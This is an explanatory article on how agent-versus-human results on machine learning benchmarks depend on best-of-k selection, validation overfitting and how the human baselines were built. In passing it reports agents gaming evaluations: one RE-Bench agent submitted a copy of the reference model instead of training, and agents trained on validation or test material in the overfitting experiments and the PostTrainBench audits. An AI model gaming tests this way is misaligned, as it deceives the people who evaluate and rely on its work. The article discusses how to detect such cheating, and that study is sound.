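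The last row is surprising, because a fixed split with hidden answers added about 15 points in AIRA2. A likely explanation is that these sessions didn't build on each other. A false score could lead to one bad submission, but it couldn't misdirect the rest of the search, as it can when AIRA2 chooses parents by score. AIRA2 also ran longer on more processors, so it had more chances to produce a false score. The intervals in the 12-hour test are wide, and Brilliantov and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

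### One bit of feedback

An agent can't overfit to validation data it has almost no information about. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how little feedback an agent needs. They gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. The agents couldn't see the validation data and could only submit models for scoring.

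In one experiment, the agents received a single bit of information about each model. The procedure is a variant of the Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards:

1. Before the run, the researchers set a maximum number of submissions (50) and of improvements (7).
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. A separate program computes the validation score and compares it with the best so far.
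4. If the new score is better, the model becomes the new best and the agent learns that it improved. Otherwise, it learns only that it did not. It never receives a number.
5. The run ends when it reaches either limit.

The agents did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that received full numerical scores. An agent deciding between quite different approaches apparently needs to know only which one is better.

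The restriction also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. The agent's choices depend on the validation data only through the replies, so each possible sequence of replies leads to one particular model. (This treats the training data and the agent's random choices as fixed.) The first submission always counts as an improvement. The model that makes the j-th improvement therefore depends only on where the other j − 1 improvements fell, and with T submissions there are at most C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities. If the validation score is close to the true score for every one of these possible models, it is close for the one that the agent actually found. With n validation rows, the difference is at most:

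√( ln(2 × C(T − 1, j − 1) / δⱼ) / (2n) )

Here δⱼ is the accepted risk that the limit fails at the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues divided a total risk of 5% equally among the seven improvements. The formula requires the loss for each row to lie between 0 and 1, as it does for classification errors.

With 5,000 validation rows, the limit is 2.4 percentage points for the first model. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible models, but the limit is only 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If the agent received each model's exact validation accuracy, there would be 5,001 possible replies to each submission, and the same argument would allow a difference of about 20 points after 50 submissions. The argument can't rule out that much overfitting, but it doesn't show that exact scores cause it.

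The actual differences were smaller. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on a separate holdout set by at most 1.9 points. A tighter formula for classification gave limits of about 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of validation data. With 500 validation rows instead of 5,000, the two limits widen to 7.5 and 14.9 points, which is too wide for most decisions about medals. The guarantee also requires that the researchers set the maximum numbers in advance and that the agent have no other source of information about the validation data. A language model that saw the data during training would break this last condition.

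### Repeating a result from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also looked at how much information a successful strategy contains. An agent with full numerical scores searched for good models, sometimes for several hundred rounds. Each time it set a new record, which the researchers call a checkpoint, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent tried to repeat the result using the summary and the training data, without access to the first agent's code or to validation scores.

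Given a 32-token summary, the third agent came within 5% of the first agent's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty summary, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent had at the start, so the summary contained useful information. A typical summary might name a type of model, an optimiser and a few settings. That is too short to describe the peculiarities of thousands of validation rows, so most of the improvement must have come from strategies that also work on other data.

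To check that the method could detect overfitting, the researchers then tried to cause it. They told agents that their only objective was to maximise the validation score, and let them open the validation data, including the answers. On some tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

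These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a 128-token summary. The agent fell more than 5% short of the validation score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to repeat a result is therefore a useful warning sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

The instruction and the access to the data changed together, so the experiment doesn't show what the instruction would do alone. In the runs with a neutral instruction and only scores as feedback, validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. This agrees with AIRA2's finding that scores alone do little harm, though both studies calculated the scores outside the agent. These results support hiding the validation answers even from an agent not told to cheat, because a program that trains on them will top any ranking by validation score.

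### A procedure for choosing

The experiments support the following procedure for someone who has to submit one result from many attempts:

1. Split the labelled data once, before the first attempt, into training, search and selection rows. Use the same split for every attempt. With few labelled rows, repeated splits may give steadier scores, but every candidate still needs the same ones.
2. Keep the answers for the search and selection rows away from the agents, and calculate all scores with a separate program.
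3. Write down the rule for the final choice in advance, including how to break near-ties.
4. When the search ends, take the few candidates with the best search scores. Three is a reasonable number, given how much the top three contained in the experiments by Toledo and colleagues.
5. Read their code. Remove any that trained on held-out data, and investigate scores that look too good.
6. Score the remaining finalists on the selection rows. Rank them by the average of the search and selection scores if the two sets are similar in size, or by the selection score alone if the agents may have overfitted to the search rows.
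7. Submit the winner and report its hidden test score, whatever it is. The validation score that won it first place is not an estimate of its performance.

No study has tested this exact combination. Steps 1 and 2 have the most support, particularly for searches that build on earlier programs. The loss of training data may cancel the benefit when the agents work independently and labelled data are scarce.

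### How to tell who made the choice

A published best-of-k result can be self-selected or oracle-selected, and some agents receive true test scores while they are still working. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment that provides these scores, with more than 200 Kaggle competitions for training and testing agents. Whenever an agent runs a complete program, the environment returns the program's actual competition score and its position on the human leaderboard. In the main tests, agents could submit as often as they liked within 15 steps, and the paper reports the better of two runs for each task.

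They also adapted AIDE to this environment, replacing validation scores with true scores both as feedback and in deciding which program to build on next. This corresponds to the third arrangement that Toledo and colleagues tested, which raised AIDE's medal rate by 16.6 points. True scores are useful as a reward for training agents, but results obtained this way are not comparable with those from ordinary AIDE on MLE-bench, even if both are labeled "AIDE".

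| How the result came about | What to look for in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | a rule that picks one submission by validation score, or a statement that the agent picks it | the main Malena and AIRA2 results |
| Oracle selection | pass@k, "best of k runs", or a maximum over test scores | o1-preview's 34.1% with eight attempts |
| Oracle selection from a shortlist | the best test score among the top few by validation | the top-three result by Toledo and colleagues |
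| True scores during the search | an agent that can request its test score, or a search policy that uses it | AIDE in MLE-Dojo |

Researchers use "best-of-k" for both kinds of selection, so the label alone doesn't show which one a paper used. The methods section usually does, if it names the data used to choose the submission. Graphs of performance over time can also help. A curve of the best test score so far can never fall, but the test score of a self-selected submission can drop when the agent switches to a program that only looks better. If the curve for a single run falls at any point, it isn't a pure oracle result, though a curve that never falls could come from either kind of selection.

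A single reported run can also involve more than one kind of selection. In each of two runs, an agent may choose among hundreds of programs by validation score (self-selection). If the researcher then reports the run with the higher test score (oracle selection), the result is higher than a user with two runs should expect.

If a paper includes the validation and test scores of every attempt, a reader can calculate both the test score of the attempt with the best validation score and the best test score overall. If it includes only the best result, with no explanation of who chose it, it is safest to treat that result as an upper limit on what the agent would have submitted.

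## What the human figure consists of

The human result in a comparison also depends on how many attempts people made and which one counted. Researchers recruited experts and timed their work for some benchmarks, and took scores from the leaderboards of finished competitions for others. People's working time, the feedback they received and the rule for which attempt counted differ between benchmarks, so "human level" means something different on each.

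### The experts in RE-Bench

In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024, METR's Neev Parikh explained where the 61 experts in RE-Bench came from. Some were professional contacts, including engineers with experience at leading AI companies. Others were graduate students from top PhD programmes, freelancers from Upwork, or applicants for METR's engineering jobs who had passed earlier rounds of tests.

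METR gave people tasks that suited their experience, and most people did only one task. Each attempt lasted eight hours, usually in one stretch. People could search the web and use language models, so the human figure is for experts working with the AI tools of 2024. METR didn't record their screens, and nobody knows how much those tools helped.

The professional contacts tended to score higher than the Upwork freelancers. Parikh expected the best engineers in the world to do substantially better than either group, but many of them work at companies METR couldn't recruit from. The same agent would rank at a lower percentile if the sample included stronger engineers.

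A person's familiarity with the work can matter more than general skill. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same small repairs to METR's internal code. RE-Bench tasks are self-contained, so nobody starts with that advantage, but someone who has spent years speeding up programs for graphics processors will still need less time to get started than a good engineer who hasn't.

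### What a RE-Bench score of 1 means

Each task comes with a working but poor program, which scores 0, and a reference solution written by the task's designer, which scores 1. According to Parikh, designers spent several days or even a week on their solutions, after reading up on the best techniques. A score of 1 is therefore a much higher standard than one expert's eight-hour attempt, although a few people scored above 1.

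Scores get harder to raise as they increase. METR left some easy improvements in the starting programs so that even weak attempts would score above zero. An agent that moves from 0 to 0.3 may have found only those, while one that moves from 0.9 to 1.2 has improved on a specialist's best work.

People and agents could both check their scores while they worked. This makes best-of-k more realistic than it is on Kaggle tasks, because someone who has made 16 attempts can see which one scored highest. Parikh named this as one condition for using best-of-k, and another was that the task must be easy to reset, so that a bad attempt does no lasting damage.

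### Splitting a time budget into attempts

METR's graphs compare agents and people at total time budgets of up to 64 hours, but no person or agent worked on a task for longer than eight hours. The longer budgets are the combined time of several separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts.

| Total budget | Agent in half-hour runs | Agent in two-hour runs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | best of 4 | 1 run | first two hours of one sitting |
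| 8 hours | best of 16 | best of 4 | one full sitting |
| 16 hours | best of 32 | best of 8 | best of 2 people |
| 32 hours | best of 64 | best of 16 | best of 4 people |
| 64 hours | best of 128 | best of 32 | best of 8 people |

METR estimated the human score for 16 hours by picking two people at random from those who had done the task and keeping the better score. It repeated this many times and averaged the results, which gave a simulated estimate of score@2. METR calculated the agents' scores the same way, but with shorter runs. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in half-hour runs and o1-preview in two-hour runs. Parikh said that 16 fresh starts did much better than one eight-hour run, because the agents tended to get stuck repeating their first approach.

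Best-of-k affects human results differently from agent results. Repeated runs of one agent differ only by chance, but four people also differ in skill, so the best of their four results is likely to come from one of the more skilled people. The 32-hour figure also doesn't show what one expert could do in 32 hours, because that expert would continue from the first day's work instead of starting again.

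The human figures for long time budgets depend on very few people, and the 64-hour figure mostly reflects seven scores, the best one on each task. The 71 attempts cover seven tasks, or about ten attempts per task. If METR drew eight different people out of ten, the top scorer would be in 80% of the draws, and that person's score would have 80% of the weight in the task's 64-hour figure. If the simulation could draw the same person more than once, the weight would be 57%.

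### The results in 2024

In METR's original results, from November 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as people at a total budget of two hours, but people scored higher at longer budgets.

The two-hour result is little evidence of a difference in skill. The human scores came from the first quarter of an eight-hour sitting, when people were mostly reading the code and looking up methods, and had no reason to hurry with six hours left. The agents wrote and tested a first program within minutes, and an agent could make four half-hour attempts in two hours. A ratio also exaggerates differences close to zero. An agent scoring 0.2 has four times the score of a person scoring 0.05, but both have made only a small part of the possible progress.

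At 64 hours, the best agents averaged about 0.6, still somewhat below the human average for a single eight-hour sitting. With eight hours in total, the agents fell between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts.

An eight-hour agent run used $123 worth of tokens on average, while METR paid a person $855, according to figures from METR's paper that The Cognitive Revolution quotes. Eight runs would cost $984 in tokens, a little more than one expert, and would provide 64 hours of agent work that scored almost as well. These figures leave out hardware, and the agents would have used eight times as much processor time as the expert. Some of the tasks need six graphics processors.

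On the graphics processor task, o1-preview beat every expert. A METR researcher later combined ideas from its solution and the human ones into a program better than any of them, whereas best-of-k would have kept only the highest-scoring solution.

### A curve that kept rising

METR's researchers had expected the agents' curves to flatten. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), Joel Becker of METR, writing as joelbkr, recalls that they thought the tasks were far too hard for models such as o1-preview. The first graphs showed steady improvement as the number of samples grew, with perhaps a slight levelling off between 12 and 20 samples. The curve still didn't flatten when the team collected more data.

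The curve shows the best of many separate attempts, whereas a single long attempt usually reached a plateau. Becker regards this distinction as unimportant on these tasks because the agents could see their scores, so a simple scaffold could run short attempts in sequence within one long attempt and keep the best.

The shape of the curve also gives some information about how the scores are distributed. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, as in METR's 2024 graph, a straight line means that every doubling of k adds the same amount. With normally distributed scores, the gains shrink, and going from 2 attempts to 4, 8 and 16 adds 0.47, 0.39 and then 0.34 standard deviations. With the heavier tail of an exponential distribution, the same steps add 0.58, 0.63 and 0.66. A straight line therefore suggests that the agents occasionally did far better than usual.

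Some of those exceptional scores may come from cheating. When METR asked agents to reduce the running time of a script that trains a model, one agent skipped the training and submitted a slightly altered copy of the reference model. Best-of-k selection will favor such a run unless someone reads the code and rejects it.

### Newer models on RE-Bench

Kwa and colleagues count a RE-Bench run as a success if it matches the average result of experts working for about eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the share of successful runs for 36 models, taken from METR's published logs.

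| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

If experts' scores are spread evenly around the average, the experts themselves would fail half of their attempts by this rule. GPT-5, at 38%, was therefore not far behind a typical expert, and Claude Opus 4.5 was probably ahead of one. Both results come from single runs, without best-of-k sampling.

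The rise is less regular than it appears in the table. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that came out several months after GPT-5, succeeded in only 25% of its runs. The 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit 38 successes in 39 runs, which is a small sample. A success rate also doesn't measure how far an agent scores above the human average. An agent that always scores just above that average has a rate of 100%, but would usually score below the best of four people.

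Google DeepMind publishes an average score instead. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), its report on that model, gives a "human-normalised" average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution cut it to 94.

That comparison suggests that a score of 1 still represents the reference solution. If so, the model did better on average than specialists who had days to work, and about twice as well as METR's experts did in a single sitting. The report doesn't give the length or number of runs, so it is unclear whether 1.27 is a typical attempt or the best of several. Either way, human experts no longer have the lead they held at eight hours in 2024.

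For some other tasks, METR leaves people's failures out of the human figure. Kwa and colleagues estimated how long people need for tasks in HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine learning and security tasks, using 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They dropped the rest, most of which were presumably failures, but an agent's failed runs still count in its success rate.

### The best of three in PaperBench

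*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate recent research. The agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and has to write code that reproduces the results without looking at the original code. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to write a marking scheme that breaks the work into small requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the submission meets, as judged by a language model.

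For the human baseline, they recruited eight people who held a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Each had passed a technical test. The baseline worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose four of the 20 papers and collected three independent attempts at each. They assigned people to the papers that they felt most confident about replicating.
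2. People worked part-time, with one graphics processor and any AI assistants they liked. They recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended.
3. After one week, the researchers evaluated the three attempts at each paper. Only the person with the best result continued, for up to three more weeks.
4. They graded saved copies of the work from different points in time.

One of the four attempts that continued ended at 24 hours, so the final comparison covers three papers. The people averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers.

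The human result, which Starace and colleagues call a best-of-three, is the later score of whoever was ahead after a week. Someone who started slowly had no chance to overtake the leader after that, so the figure may be lower than the best of three complete attempts, although it is probably still well above a typical attempt. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

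The agent had no such advantage, since its results are averages over three runs. The researchers also picked the best person by grading the work. Neither people nor agents could do this for themselves, because they didn't see the marking scheme while working. An agent that made three attempts at a paper would have had to guess which was best. RE-Bench, by contrast, gives a running score on most of its tasks.

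People also had more time. Becker points out that the human figure reflects 48 hours of work, while the agents were usually limited to 12. The shorter limit mattered little for o1, which made most of its progress within an hour. Its average over all 20 papers was 24.4% with the usual limit and only 26.0% with 36 hours. o1 was ahead of the people at first, but they overtook it after about 24 hours. Becker thinks the 12-hour limit was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but expects those of April 2026 to make much better use of extra time. The human figure of 41.4% may be a fair target for newer agents, but o1's result is a poor guide to how close they are to reaching it.

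Some benchmarks include no human attempts. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours and one processor to train a raw language model further so that it does well on a given test. The only human result for comparison is the finished version that the model's developer released. A whole company produced that version, and Becker puts the cost at orders of magnitude more than that of the agent's tokens. For WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, the only human figure is the benchmark author's estimate that each task would take a person a few hours.

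### Kaggle leaderboards in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues took the human results in MLE-bench from Kaggle leaderboards, which they saved between May and August 2024, and recruited no participants themselves. The Kaggle entrants worked under very different conditions from the agents.

| | Kaggle entrants | Agents in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | often weeks or months | 24 hours |
| Who did the work | individuals or teams | one agent |
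| Feedback from the organisers | a score for each submission, often up to five a day | a check of the file format, without a score |
| Hardware | a free 16 GB processor from Kaggle, or their own | one 24 GB processor |
| Test data | the original test set | often a new one made from the training data |
| Methods and software | those of the time | those of 2024 |

A Kaggle competition can have a public and a private leaderboard. Entrants see their public scores while they work. Chan and colleagues found that submissions sometimes overfitted to those scores, so they ranked the agents against the private leaderboard. Public feedback can still greatly improve an entrant's private rank. At five submissions a day, a team in a three-month competition could test 450 versions and drop every idea that didn't help on real test data. The agents had to rely on validation scores they calculated themselves.

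A leaderboard position can therefore result from a long search. If the rules count the better of a team's two final submissions, the position also reflects a best-of-two selection, similar to the shortlists in the previous section. The team must nominate both submissions before it knows their private scores, so this is much weaker than oracle selection over all its work.

The new test sets make the comparison less exact. Chan and colleagues checked that the sample submission, which Kaggle supplies to show the format, scored about the same on the old and new data, and that gold-medal solutions gave results in line with the leaderboard. These checks would catch a large shift, but on a crowded leaderboard a tiny difference in score can move an entry many places. The new split can also put the agents at a disadvantage, because moving some of the original training data into the test set leaves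 them with less to train on than the original entrants had.

### Why a medal is not a typical person's result

The medal rules set the share of human teams that win a medal: 10% in the largest competitions, 40% in the smallest, and something in between for the rest. A randomly chosen leaderboard entry would therefore have a 10% to 40% chance of a medal, depending on the mix of competitions. o1-preview's medal rate of 16.9% with one attempt falls within that range. It would be about a sixth of human performance only if the human contestant won a medal every time.

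Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions, and those medals took years to collect. An agent that wins medals in three quarters of the competitions is therefore far better than a typical entrant.

The median gives a simpler comparison. Half of all human entries beat it by definition, while o1-preview beat it in 29.4% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 14.4%, so o1-preview did clearly worse than a typical entry. Part of the difference arises because one in six of o1-preview's attempts ended without a valid submission. These attempts count against o1-preview, but a person who gives up before submitting never appears on a leaderboard. Among its valid submissions, o1-preview beat the median about 36% of the time.

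Pass@k can make an average contestant look like a regular medal winner. If luck alone determined the ranking of 1,000 equally good teams in a competition, another team of the same standard would have a 10% chance of a medal with one attempt and a 52% chance of at least one medal with seven.

Comparisons of gold medals also need care. Kaggle requires five for its top rank, Grandmaster, and o1-preview won about seven per pass through MLE-bench. But Chan and colleagues point out that some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals on Kaggle, that the data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's, and that the agents often had newer technology than the people they beat. For example, a free software library may now include as standard a method that once won a competition.

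That last advantage grows every year, because the leaderboards stay the same while models and software improve. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) reported that the small, cheap model of that name scored 39.2% on MLE-bench, up from 22.0% for the previous version. If this is the usual medal rate, the model does better than o1-preview did with eight attempts.

### Medical imaging in ReX-MLE

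Agents did far worse against a different set of leaderboards. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) took 20 tasks from ten medical imaging competitions on Grand Challenge, a website similar to Kaggle. In most of the tasks, the agent must train a model that outlines or locates something in a scan, such as a tumour or an artery. The paper tested AIDE, ML-Master and a third scaffold, R&D-Agent, with GPT-5 as the main model. Each agent had 24 hours per task and Nvidia H100 processors, which are much faster than the one in the original MLE-bench tests. The agents also received the grading program, so they could apply the official metrics to their own validation data.

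The average percentiles were 12.2 for R&D-Agent, 9.1 for AIDE and 4.5 for ML-Master. Kenia and colleagues ranked the agents only against the ten best human entries in each competition, or fewer where ten weren't available, so these percentiles aren't comparable with those on MLE-bench. In a competition with 100 teams, an agent that lost to the top ten but beat the other 90 would get a percentile of 0 here and 90 under the formula used for MLE-bench.

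The scores show that most of these failures were not near misses. The table lists four of the 20 tasks, with percentiles in brackets.

| Task | AIDE | ML-Master | R&D-Agent | Winning human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining stroke damage in brain scans | 0.04 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.02 (0) | 0.79 |
| Outlining brain arteries in MR scans | 0.11 (0) | 0.48 (0) | 0.73 (3) | 0.88 |
| Locating brain arteries in CT scans | 0.67 (38) | 0.65 (25) | 0.70 (56) | 0.79 |
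| Rating the quality of CT images | 2.62 (33) | 2.50 (0) | 2.66 (50) | 2.74 |

In the first three tasks, the score measures how much the predicted region overlaps with the true one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A score of 0.04 for stroke damage means the agent's model was useless. In the last two tasks, R&D-Agent was about level with the middle of the top ten, which is a strong result even though a percentile of 50 or 56 looks mediocre.

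An agent with a lower main score can also get a higher percentile. In another artery-outlining task, AIDE scored 0.01 and R&D-Agent 0.50, but AIDE's percentile was 10 and R&D-Agent's was 0. Kenia and colleagues rank every submission on several metrics and average the ranks, so a nearly empty prediction can move up the ranking because of a secondary metric.

Kenia and colleagues also tested whether the agents simply lacked medical knowledge. For the ten medical competitions from MLE-bench where the winning team had published a written description of its method, they gave the agents that description but not the code. With it, AIDE improved on four competitions, did worse on five and produced no result on the tenth, as before. It stayed below the human gold standard on all ten. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't do the engineering even when they knew what to build. For example,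 they suspect that the agents failed on tissue slides because a single image can contain billions of pixels, and a program has to cut it into pieces before a model can process it.

The tests used models from 2025. GPT-5 succeeded in 38% of its RE-Bench runs, far less often than Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may do considerably better on medical images too.

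## Deciding whether the comparison is fair

Even when we know how both scores were produced, whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. In the discussion under *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, the benchmark's creator wrote that a "fair" comparison depends on what the human baseline is meant to represent. The right number of agent attempts also depends on the purpose. Sixteen attempts are too many for a test of one agent's skill but may be too few for a test of what a company could achieve with its computing budget.

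### Skill, price and capacity

To measure how skilled one agent is, researchers should give it a single attempt with the same hours, tools and feedback that a person had. They still need to repeat the attempt to get a reliable average, and they should use that average rather than the best result.

A manager choosing between an agent and a contractor wants to know what a given sum buys. Best-of-k is fair for this purpose if the price covers all k attempts and the work of choosing among them. METR's Neev Parikh said on The Cognitive Revolution that an evaluator has to pay for every run to justify having the best one.

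A government or an AI company may want to know what an organisation could produce with many copies of an agent. In that case, only hardware and money limit k. The comparison should be with a team of human engineers, because an organisation with that much money would assign more than one person to the work.

An agent can be less skilled than human engineers but cost less, so a report that "agents beat people" is incomplete without specifying whether the comparison is of skill or price.

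### Arguments for counting the best attempt

People rarely make 16 attempts at a job, because it would cost too much. An agent's attempts are cheap and can run in parallel, so a comparison that allows the agent only one attempt leaves out one of its main practical advantages.

When the score is visible, a short script can run k attempts and keep the best, so it takes little skill to get the advantage of best-of-k sampling. If a test forbids such a script, its results partly reflect how little effort the evaluator put into the scaffold.

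Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, objected that best-of-k is much less appealing if every attempt uses something scarce, such as time on expensive processors. Parikh agreed, but answered that an agent can also split a fixed budget across several attempts. Sixteen half-hour attempts use no more processor time than one eight-hour attempt, and they did much better in METR's tests.

Best-of-k may even be too strict on agents, because each independent attempt starts without the lessons of the others. Parikh called it inefficient to try 16 times and throw away everything learned each time. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 research tasks from September 2026, gives an idea of how much such lessons can help. The researchers condensed the lessons of earlier long runs into one sentence and gave it to an agent starting afresh. On 22 tasks, this hint raised Claude Opus 5's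 average score in a short run from 0.441 to 0.547. A full run, which could last 24 hours, reached 0.592, so the hint achieved about 70% of the gain from the longer run.

### Agents that stop too early

Joel Becker of METR argues that many benchmarks underrate agents by stopping them too early. In Becker's view, an agent should work until its performance levels off or, for a reader who cares about cost, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

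One of Becker's examples is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which paired each of four small language models with each of seven tests and gave agents ten hours and one Nvidia H100 processor per pair. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the finished versions that the models' developers released averaged 51.1%.

Many agents used only part of their ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped after two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex, even at high reasoning effort, stopped after about an hour and 40 minutes. Among agents with the same scaffold, those that worked longer tended to score higher. This fits Becker's argument, although better models may simply work longer.

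A longer time limit doesn't help an agent that stops early. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in well under ten, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. More reasoning had mixed effects. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%, using 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score fell from 19.7% to 17.2% with almost twice as many tokens, though that drop could be chance.

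The simplest remedy for an agent that stops early is to tell it to continue, as Malena's scaffold does. Since April 2026, the PostTrainBench leaderboard has listed some agents a second time as "Reprompted", meaning they were told to continue whenever they stopped early. Newer models have also improved within the original limit. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

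PostTrainBench's comparison of agents with human developers is uneven in both directions. According to Rank and colleagues, developers use thousands of processor hours to train a model, compared with ten for an agent. But a developer's model has to do well on all seven tests and many other tasks, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. Training for a single test helps explain how one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly formed command, when Google's own finished version scores 67%.

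In the standard version of WeirdML, another of Becker's examples, a model writes code for each of 17 tasks without first exploring the data, and the code can run for at most two minutes. The model submits five times and sees its test accuracy after each of the first four. Only its best submission counts, so the standard score is already a best-of-five with feedback from the test. Becker compares the few dollars such a run costs with the hundreds of dollars a person's time would cost.

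An agentic variant of WeirdML gave two models a coding agent, a processor and up to 20 million tokens per task. The models could explore the data and test their code before using their five submissions.

| Model | Standard score | Cost per task | Agentic score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | $1.80 | 87.9% | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | $2.60 | 88.3% | $5.30 |

Spending two to five times as much raised both scores, and the cost was still a small fraction of a person's. This supports Becker, but the models also got better tools, so the extra spending alone may not explain the gain. On some tasks the models trained a model in advance and pasted its weights into the submission, which avoided the two-minute limit without breaking the rules.

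The agents seldom beat the best score that any model had previously reached on a task, but mostly came close to it more reliably. Best-of-k on the standard version might therefore have produced part of the same gain.

On MLE-bench, Brilliantov and colleagues found that results with Malena and three rival scaffolds rose quickly and levelled off after about five to ten hours. Twenty-four hours is roughly enough for one session on one processor by Becker's first definition, but not by the cost definition, because a session costs far less than an expert's work on the same competition.

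Becker expects more tokens to help most on big software projects that divide into parts and on machine learning experiments where it is useful to try many options that take few resources to test. Becker doesn't claim that more tokens help everywhere, and METR doesn't yet know where the limits are.

### Objections and replies

Comparing the best of 16 agents with an average person favours the agents, because people would gain from retries too. Evaluators can correct this by applying best-of-k to both sides, as METR did in RE-Bench. An evaluator who cares about price must also count the cost of the extra people. Four experts cost four times as much as one, which is why employers seldom hire four to do the same job separately.

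Best-of-k also needs a reliable score. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that without a running score like RE-Bench's, an agent would have to write its own tests or estimate its own chance of success, which is much harder. Evaluators can address this by reporting the result the agent itself chose, so that its errors of judgement count against it as a contractor's would.

Self-selection doesn't solve the problem of cheating, which grows with the number of attempts. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the PostTrainBench runs. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for using test material in training 12 times in 84 runs. Eight of those flags concerned HumanEval, a programming test used in only 12 of the runs. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

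Another objection is that best-of-k favors erratic agents over steadier ones that are better on average. The erratic agent is more valuable to someone who can discard failures without consequence, but a single attempt is the right test for someone who can't, such as an engineer changing a live system.

People learn from one attempt to the next, but METR's human figures beyond eight hours do not account for this. Agents could also learn between attempts if the scaffold passed on their notes and programs. Starting over each time therefore puts both humans and agents at a disadvantage, and it is unclear which it affects more.

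Together, these objections rule out best-of-k as a measure of one agent's skill, but it can still be used for questions about price or capacity, where retries are part of what the money buys. For those questions, the objections are reasons to count the cost of every attempt, check for cheating and let the human engineers spend their budget just as freely.

### Ways of matching the two sides

METR matched people and agents by time, which was simpler to get right than money. Parikh explained on The Cognitive Revolution that matching by money would be a useful alternative, but would require varying spending on labour and computing separately, which is hard when each human attempt takes a full day.

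An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Scores are in standard deviations, and the average person scores 0 in an eight-hour day. Agents' scores have the same spread but average −1.5, and each attempt takes half an hour. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and a person's day costs $800, both including hardware. The person's programs use the processor for only two of the eight hours, while an agent's attempt uses it for the full half hour.

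| What is equal | Agent attempts | Expected agent result | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 | −1.50 | person |
| Processor time (2 hours) | 4 | −0.47 | person |
| Total working time (8 hours) | 16 | +0.27 | agents |
| Total working time, without visible test scores | 16 | −0.25 | person |
| Money ($800) | 40 | +0.66 | agents |
| Wall-clock time (8 hours, with eight machines for the agents) | 128 | +1.09 | agents |

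In the row without visible test scores, the agents choose by a validation score in which noise accounts for half the variance. This change alone is enough to change the winner. In the last row, an organisation with eight machines could also have a person work at each one. The best of eight people would average +1.42 and beat the 128 agent attempts, though the people would cost $6,400 and the agents $2,560.

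The rows for 40 and 128 attempts depend heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the scores have a ceiling, the agents could still lose with that many attempts.

What to hold equal also depends on the question. A comparison of skill calls for equal attempts and equal conditions, while a purchasing decision calls for equal spending. Wall-clock time matters to someone with a deadline, and processor time matters when processors are the bottleneck, as they may be inside an AI company. Equal access to scores matters in every case, because seeing scores affects both how well each side works and how well it can choose among its attempts.

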